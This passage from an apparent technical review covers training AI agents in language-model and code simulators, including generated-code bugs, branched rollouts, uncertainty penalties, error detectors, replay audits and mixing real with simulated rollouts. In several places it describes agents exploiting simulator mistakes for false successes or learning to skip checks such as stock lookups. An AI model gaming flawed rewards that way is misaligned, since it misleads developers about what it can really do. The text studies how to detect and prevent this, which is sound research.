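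Generating the rules can take very little work. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household simulator that lets an agent try out plans before acting. For each type of action, a GPT model wrote one Python function that checks whether the action is possible and another that changes the state. Opening a fridge and opening a cabinet use the same functions, so a few dozen action types cover every object. Such a check could have rejected the unsupported command in the tissue-box rollout.

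Writing the functions took about 2,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens for the whole experiment, whereas a language model simulator uses tokens at every step. With the full method, which also uses a language model to explore and to narrow the search, the agent solved 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar settings and 98.5% in unfamiliar ones. The method assumes that actions have predictable results and that only the agent's actions change the environment.

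Generated code does not always keep the state. In *Code2World* (2026), a model simulates graphical apps by writing the code for the next screen, which a program then displays. The code preserves layout that a text description would lose, and it handles text-heavy screens better than an image generator does. But the model predicts a new screen after each action, and the code describes only how that screen looks. If the model fails to account for the 300 dollars the customer has spent, the screen will display properly but show the wrong balance.

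A language model can still handle the parts of an environment that are hard to express as rules. In the lamp shop, code could track the stock and orders while a model writes product reviews and customers' emails, so a false sentence in an email would not change the stock. The model could still contradict the database, for example by promising delivery tomorrow for a lamp that is out of stock, so numbers and delivery dates should come directly from the database. Li and colleagues' survey describes combinations of code and language models as underexplored.

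### Bugs in generated code

Generated code can contain silent errors of its own. If the model leaves out the line that deducts ordered lamps, orders never reduce the stock, but every confirmation still looks right. The bug affects all rollouts in the same way, so its effect on training does not average out. In this respect, the generated code can be worse than a language model simulator that only occasionally omits the deduction.

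But a bug in code is much easier to find and fix than an error by a language model, which may pass the same test ten times and then fail it. With code, a developer can order three lamps, check the stock, and get the same wrong answer every time. The developer can then read the code to find the missing line, and once it is added, every later order deducts the lamps.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in raw generated web environments had a working solution of limited length. Checks based on fixed rules removed simple structural errors but missed workflow defects that made tasks impossible. A single review by a language model also left many of these defects.

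Agents trained in the raw environments learned poorly, because the environment caused many of their failures. Agents trained in verified environments did better in new environments, although the new ones were also synthetic. This is evidence that errors in an environment can hold back learning, but an impossible task is easier to notice than a missing deduction.

Tests catch errors only in the behavior they cover. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) generates whole websites but tests and repairs only the functions that its tasks need. If a task involves finding products under 50 dollars, a test checks that the search returns exactly those products. An agent in training may visit other parts of the site, where bugs can remain. Tests can also miss errors in the functions they cover, because a language model generates both the tests and the code from the same task description and may misunderstand a rule in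 the same way in both.

EnvScaler checks for errors more actively. According to Li and colleagues' survey, one agent tries unusual calls while another inspects the resulting changes to the state. This could reveal a missing deduction even if the confirmation is correct. But an environment needs a pass accuracy of only 0.85, so some errors can remain. *Agent World Model* acknowledges that subtle bugs and logical inconsistencies can escape its runtime checks too.

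Some environments are simple enough for more exhaustive checks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes AutoWebWorld, which defines a website as a set of states and the allowed transitions between them. A program can then systematically list paths through the site and verify them. In a shop with 1,000 products, this method could cover the stages of an order, such as paid, shipped and cancelled, but not every possible stock list.

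Code that passes all such tests may still differ from the real system it imitates, because the tests only check whether the code follows its specification. A real airline, for example, may have rules that the specification leaves out.

### Cost, coverage and remaining errors

The methods differ most in what a developer needs to have at the start.

| Method | Main cost | Where it works best | Errors that remain |
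|---|---|---|---|
| State and code in the prompt | Longer prompts at every step | Small sets of records with written rules | Wrong or missing updates |
| Fine-tuning on correct updates | Recorded steps from an executor | Tools similar to those in the data | Updates with many different changes, often silent |
| Training with BehR | Real rollouts and about two days on eight GPUs | Environments where agents often fail on replay | Wrong states behind correct replies |
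| Real observations | Access to the real system | Information that the agent does not change | Wrong updates after the agent acts |
| Rollouts from several agents | Real runs with each agent | Agents unlike those in the original data | More false successes in the SciWorld test |
| Code or a database | Writing and testing each environment | Systems with explicit rules | Repeatable bugs and misunderstood rules |

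Four of the six methods need data from a working executor or a real system, but many developers use simulation to avoid needing either. These methods are most useful when real interactions are possible but slow or expensive. For a system that exists only as a description, the main choice is between a prompted simulator and generated code. A prompted simulator can simulate any tool immediately, while generated code takes more work to set up but then needs almost no compute per step.

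Li and colleagues' survey recommends code where the rules are fixed and a programmer could write them down, and a language model where the environment depends on broad knowledge of the world. Many environments need both. A travel site needs exact bookings and payments, but also hotel descriptions and replies from customer service. A developer could start by writing code for the calls that change bookings and payments, and leave the descriptions to the model. The code would then deduct the 300 dollars from the gift card even if the model described the hotel wrongly.

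## How can training be protected from the errors that remain?

The most dependable protection is to use the executor for a small part of training, to check rewards and supply some real rollouts. Shorter simulated rollouts also help in principle, because errors have fewer steps in which to spread. Penalties for uncertain steps are less reliable, because when several simulators make the same mistake, the step may not be flagged as uncertain.

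### Short rollouts from real states

A developer can start a simulation partway through a real rollout and stop it after a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* developed this idea for simulated robots in 2019, in an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It repeats four steps:

1. Train a model of the environment on all the real steps collected so far.
2. Let the current policy act in the real environment, and store the states it reaches.
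3. Pick stored states at random and simulate k steps from each, using the current policy.
4. Update the policy on the simulated steps.

These *branched rollouts* provide plenty of training data while keeping every simulated step within k steps of a real state. The drawback is that the stored states come from earlier policies, and the current policy might reach different ones.

The paper's return bound includes both problems. Let V(π) be the policy's real value and Vₖ(π) its value in branched rollouts of length k. After combining two of its terms, the bound is

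V(π) ≥ Vₖ(π) − (2r/(1 − γ)) × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m].

Here r is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. ε_π limits how much the current policy's choices differ from those of the policy that reached the stored states, and ε_m limits the model's average error per step. A longer branch shrinks the first term in the brackets but enlarges the second. Going from k to k + 1 steps saves γᵏε_π and costs ε_m, so another step is worthwhile only if

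ε_m < γᵏε_π.

With γ = 0.95 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length is 32 steps for an error rate of 2% and 9 steps for 6.4%. At 32%, GLM-5's silent-error rate for single changes, it is best not to simulate at all. These lengths are only a rough guide, because the bound is very loose. Even at 2%, it allows an error of 41 in a total reward that cannot exceed 20.

A more cautious version of the bound assumes that the model's error grows by 2ε_π as the policy changes. Each extra step then always adds more to the bound than it removes, so the best k is 0. To justify using the model, the paper measures how fast the model's error actually grows, and finds that models trained on more data stay more accurate when the policy changes.

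In experiments with Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead adapts the length to the model's uncertainty.

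### Restoring a real state for an agent with tools

To branch from a real state, the developer has to restore it. This is fairly easy for the airline in τ-bench. The developer can copy the database before a call or, because the tools are deterministic, repeat the recorded calls on a fresh copy. The agent and the simulated customer also need the conversation up to that point. In a terminal, the state includes files and running programs. If the agent has sent an email or paid a bill through a live service, restoring a copy can't undo it.

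The simulator needs the restored state too, usually as text. The terminal simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* can receive a snapshot of the machine at the start of a task, but a branch that starts partway through the task would need a new snapshot.

Rewards are another difficulty. MBPO receives a reward at every step and estimates the rewards that would follow the branch, whereas GRPO for agents usually relies on one reward at the end of the task. A developer could branch a few steps before the end of a real rollout and let the agent try eight endings. In the lamp shop with two warehouses, the executor would process the first order and correctly leave one lamp in the north. An agent that then looked up the stock in simulation would have a good chance of reading the right number, so the check would still be useful.

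Mao and colleagues came closest to testing this with language agents. They started with an agent that had trained in simulated WebShop for 75 updates. In half of its task groups, they then had the simulator predict each page from the real history. After 150 updates, the agent solved 45.0% of 200 test tasks in the real shop, compared with 56.5% for an agent trained in the simulator throughout.

The treatment may have made the agent's pages inconsistent, because each one continued from a real page that the agent had not seen. Branched rollouts avoid this problem because the agent and the simulator share a history. The result is therefore weak evidence against branching, but it shows that giving the simulator a correct history is not enough.

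### Penalties for uncertain steps

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, addressed a case in which the agent can learn only from recorded data, like a developer who has nothing but a system's logs. They trained a model on the data and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

The term u is the estimated error of the model's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return cannot exceed its real return, so the agent cannot make a policy look better than it is by exploiting the model's mistakes. The required penalty is severe. With rewards of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.95 and error measured as total variation distance, λ is 19, so an estimated error of 6% more than cancels the largest possible reward for a step.

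Nobody knows the true error during training, so Yu and colleagues estimated it from the variance of the model's predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such methods typically measure how much several models disagree, which reveals uncertainty caused by limited data.

A developer could send each call to three language-model simulators and let u be the share of pairs that disagree about the new state. If one simulator fails to deduct the ordered lamps, two of the three pairs disagree and u is 2/3. If all three fail to deduct them, u is 0 and the false success keeps its full reward. This violates the guarantee's condition that the estimated error be at least as large as the true error.

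There is a real risk that simulators will agree on the same error. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, four models rejected the same valid wildlife sightings, so a panel of those models would have been unanimously wrong. If three simulators each omit a deduction in 30% of orders, all three omit it in 2.7% of orders when their mistakes are independent, but in 30% when they misread the same rule in the same orders. Asking one model three times has the same weakness, because its answers may vary where it is unsure but not where it is confidently wrong. Training against several simulators, one of the remedies for simulator collapse, also offers little protection from errors they share.

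Penalizing an agent when simulators give different results can discourage it from checking its work. Suppose all the simulators confirm an order, but only some reduce the stock. If the developer compares only replies, the difference first appears when the agent looks up the stock, so the agent is penalized for the lookup and learns to skip it. Comparing the stored states would put the penalty on the order, where the mistake happened, though the developer would still have to ignore harmless differences such as timestamps.

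No published study appears to have tested a disagreement penalty on agents trained in language model simulators.

### Training a model to detect errors

Another approach is to train a separate model to recognise simulator errors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HaWMPO* for robots that learn in generated video. Their simulator predicts the next eight frames from a robot's actions. To train the detector, they had the simulator predict frames for recorded actions, then compared its video with the real recording on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. This comparison produced a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, which the detector learned to estimate without seeing the real recording.

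During reinforcement learning, the score reduces the reward R of each segment:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

With α = 0.3, a segment with a reward of 1 and a hallucination score of 0.5 receives 0.85. The table shows success rates on three sets of tasks from LIBERO. This robotics benchmark runs in a physics simulator and is the reference here.

| Tasks | Before reinforcement learning | Without detector | With detector |
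|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in generated video. The detector added 2.8 points on average but slightly lowered success on the Goal tasks. With a stronger penalty, α = 1, success on those tasks rose to 66.2%, but a developer can find the right strength only by testing in the reference environment. On a physical robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and its strongest competitor in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

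On 50 segments labelled by people, the detector scored a hallucinated segment higher than an accurate one about 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A sharp picture can still be false, and so can a well-written tool reply.

Chen and colleagues' method would be harder to apply to a database, because a silent error leaves no trace in the reply, whereas a misplaced object is usually visible in a video. A detector for silent errors would have to read the old records, the call and the predicted changes, and training it would require correct states from an executor. If the detector and the simulator came from the same language model, they might overlook the same side effects.

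The formula also fails to correct some errors. If a false rejection gives a rollout a reward of 0, the reward stays at 0 whatever the hallucination score. And if every successful rollout in a GRPO group has the same score, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. An omission that affects all eight rollouts equally would therefore not be penalised, even if the detector flagged it.

### How many rollouts to replay

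A *replay audit* needs an executor but no detector. The developer picks simulated rollouts at random, runs their actions in the executor and counts the false successes. If a fraction p of rollouts contains a false success, the chance of finding at least one in n independent replays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. A 10% rate needs 29 replays for the same chance, and a 1% rate needs 299. The developer can save effort by replaying only reported successes. If the simulator reports success in half of the rollouts, a 5% rate among all rollouts is a 10% rate among the reported successes, so 29 replays are enough.

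Finding no false successes in an audit of 59 rollouts suggests that their rate is below 5%, but 10,000 training rollouts could still contain several hundred. Estimating the rate takes more replays than detecting the problem. If 3 of 59 rollouts are false successes, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Narrowing it to 3% to 7% takes about 460 replays.

The formula also assumes that the sampled rollouts are independent. Eight attempts at the same task may all rely on the same missing deduction, so it is better to sample one attempt from each of many tasks.

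Audits need to be repeated during training because the agent changes. At the rates Mao and colleagues found in WebShop, 59 replays would have revealed about two false successes after 30 updates and seven or eight after 75. A developer who tolerates a false-success rate of 5% could pause training when 59 replays reveal seven or more, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 5%. The developer could then return to an earlier version of the agent or repair the simulator.

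### Correcting rewards with replays

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer can keep only the rollouts that also succeed on replay. This removes false successes, but it keeps rollouts in which the agent skipped a check and got lucky.

For reinforcement learning, the developer can replace the simulated reward with the real one. Mao and colleagues continued training one agent for 30 updates in two ways, both using the real-history treatment. The agent reached 60.0% in the real shop when trained with real rewards and 51.0% when trained with simulated rewards.

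A second experiment was less encouraging. It started from the agent with 75 simulated updates and used real rewards in half of the groups, but left the simulator's history unchanged. The agent was ahead of simulator-only training at first but finished slightly behind, at 54.0% compared with 56.5%. When half of the groups instead ran entirely in the real shop, the agent reached 63.5%. This fits the prediction that correct rewards cannot make up for false observations. But these are single training runs with only 200 test tasks, so the small gap to simulator-only training could be due to chance.

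When only some groups can be replayed, it matters which ones are chosen. Correcting a GRPO group of eight false successes changes nothing, but correcting one false success in a mixed group can change every rollout's score. Mao and colleagues therefore trained a simple text classifier to estimate each rollout's chance of real success. They used these estimates to predict how much a replay would change each group's scores, then replayed the top 4 of every 16 groups.

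When training continued from the agent with 75 simulated updates, the agent reached 62.0% on 500 test tasks if the classifier chose which groups to replay, compared with 55.0% if the groups were chosen at random. When training started from scratch, the classifier's average advantage over three runs was only 3.0 points. Training the classifier also took 13,248 replayed rollouts, with about three times as many replayed actions as one of those runs from scratch, so it saves execution only if the developer reuses it. The developer still needs a random sample for the audit, because the selected groups can't be used to estimate how common errors are overall.

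*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a few real results to correct simulated rewards. The agents write machine learning programs, and a language model predicts each program's score. The real environment also runs about 10% of the groups of programs. The method fits a curve to these pairs of predicted and real scores, uses it to convert predicted scores into real ones, and gives the real results more weight when the predictions get worse.

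| Training of the 9-billion-parameter agent | Average leaderboard percentile | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Real execution only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted scores only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Real and predicted scores, uncorrected | 16.8 | Not reported |
| Real and predicted scores, corrected | 21.6 | 349 |

The corrected method did better than real execution at less than a third of the cost, whereas mixing the two kinds of scores without correction did worse. Yang and colleagues also prove that a consistent bias in the rewards can keep training from reaching the best possible result, however long it runs.

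However, the correction depends only on the predicted score. In the lamp shop, a false success and a real one both have a simulated reward of 1, so the curve would change both by the same amount. It can correct simulated rewards that are too high overall, but not rewards that are too high only for agents that skip the stock check.

### Mixing real and simulated rollouts

Real rollouts provide correct observations as well as correct rewards. Mao and colleagues compared several ways of dividing 150 updates between the real shop and the simulator, running each task group entirely in one or the other. This makes sense with GRPO, because if a group mixed the two and the simulator were easier, the simulated rollouts would get higher scores for that reason alone.

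| Training schedule | Groups in the real shop, of 2,400 | Success after 120 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shop only | 2,400 | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Half and half from the start | 1,200 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Real shop for 75 updates, then simulator | 1,200 | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Simulator for 75 updates, then real shop | 1,200 | 57.5% | 62.5% |
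| Real shop for 30 updates, then half and half | 1,440 | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Real shop for 30 updates, then a growing real share | 1,440 | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Real shop for 30 updates, then a shrinking real share | 1,440 | 65.5% | 64.5% |

The three schedules that began with 30 real updates and then mixed the two sources finished highest. Their lead is uncertain, though, because the best one rose by 16 points in its last 30 updates, so its final score may be partly luck. Training in the real shop alone had reached 66.0% after 90 updates, with the same 1,440 real groups. The results support mixing as a way to use simulation without much loss, but do not establish that mixing beats real training alone.

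Real rollouts can also come from recordings. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents on simulated rollouts interleaved with recorded expert ones, without using live websites. The recordings contain correct replies, but only to the actions the expert took. If the agent tries something else, the simulator has to supply the reply.

New real rollouts can also serve as training data for the simulator, so that it keeps up with the agent's changing behaviour. Li and colleagues describe web agents trained this way in their survey, but they find little evidence from other fields. In their view, keeping an open-ended simulator faithful while the agent explores is an unsolved problem.

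### Training without an executor

Without an executor, these methods can do much less. Logs of past interactions preserve some of their value.

| Method | If the system survives only in logs | If the tools never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Branched rollouts | Can start from logged states, if the logs contain them | Can start only from invented states |
| Disagreement penalty | Finds some errors but misses shared ones | Finds calls that the tool description leaves unclear |
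| Trained detector | Can learn from logged replies, but not from unrecorded states | Has to learn from other tools |
| Replay audit | Can check only actions that appear in the logs from the same state | Impossible |
| Mixing | Can add recorded rollouts | Can add real rollouts with other tools |

A developer who trains an agent on invented tools can still run some of the training in an environment with an executor, such as the airline in τ-bench. If the agent stops looking up gift card balances there as simulated training continues, it may be learning from the simulator to skip checks.
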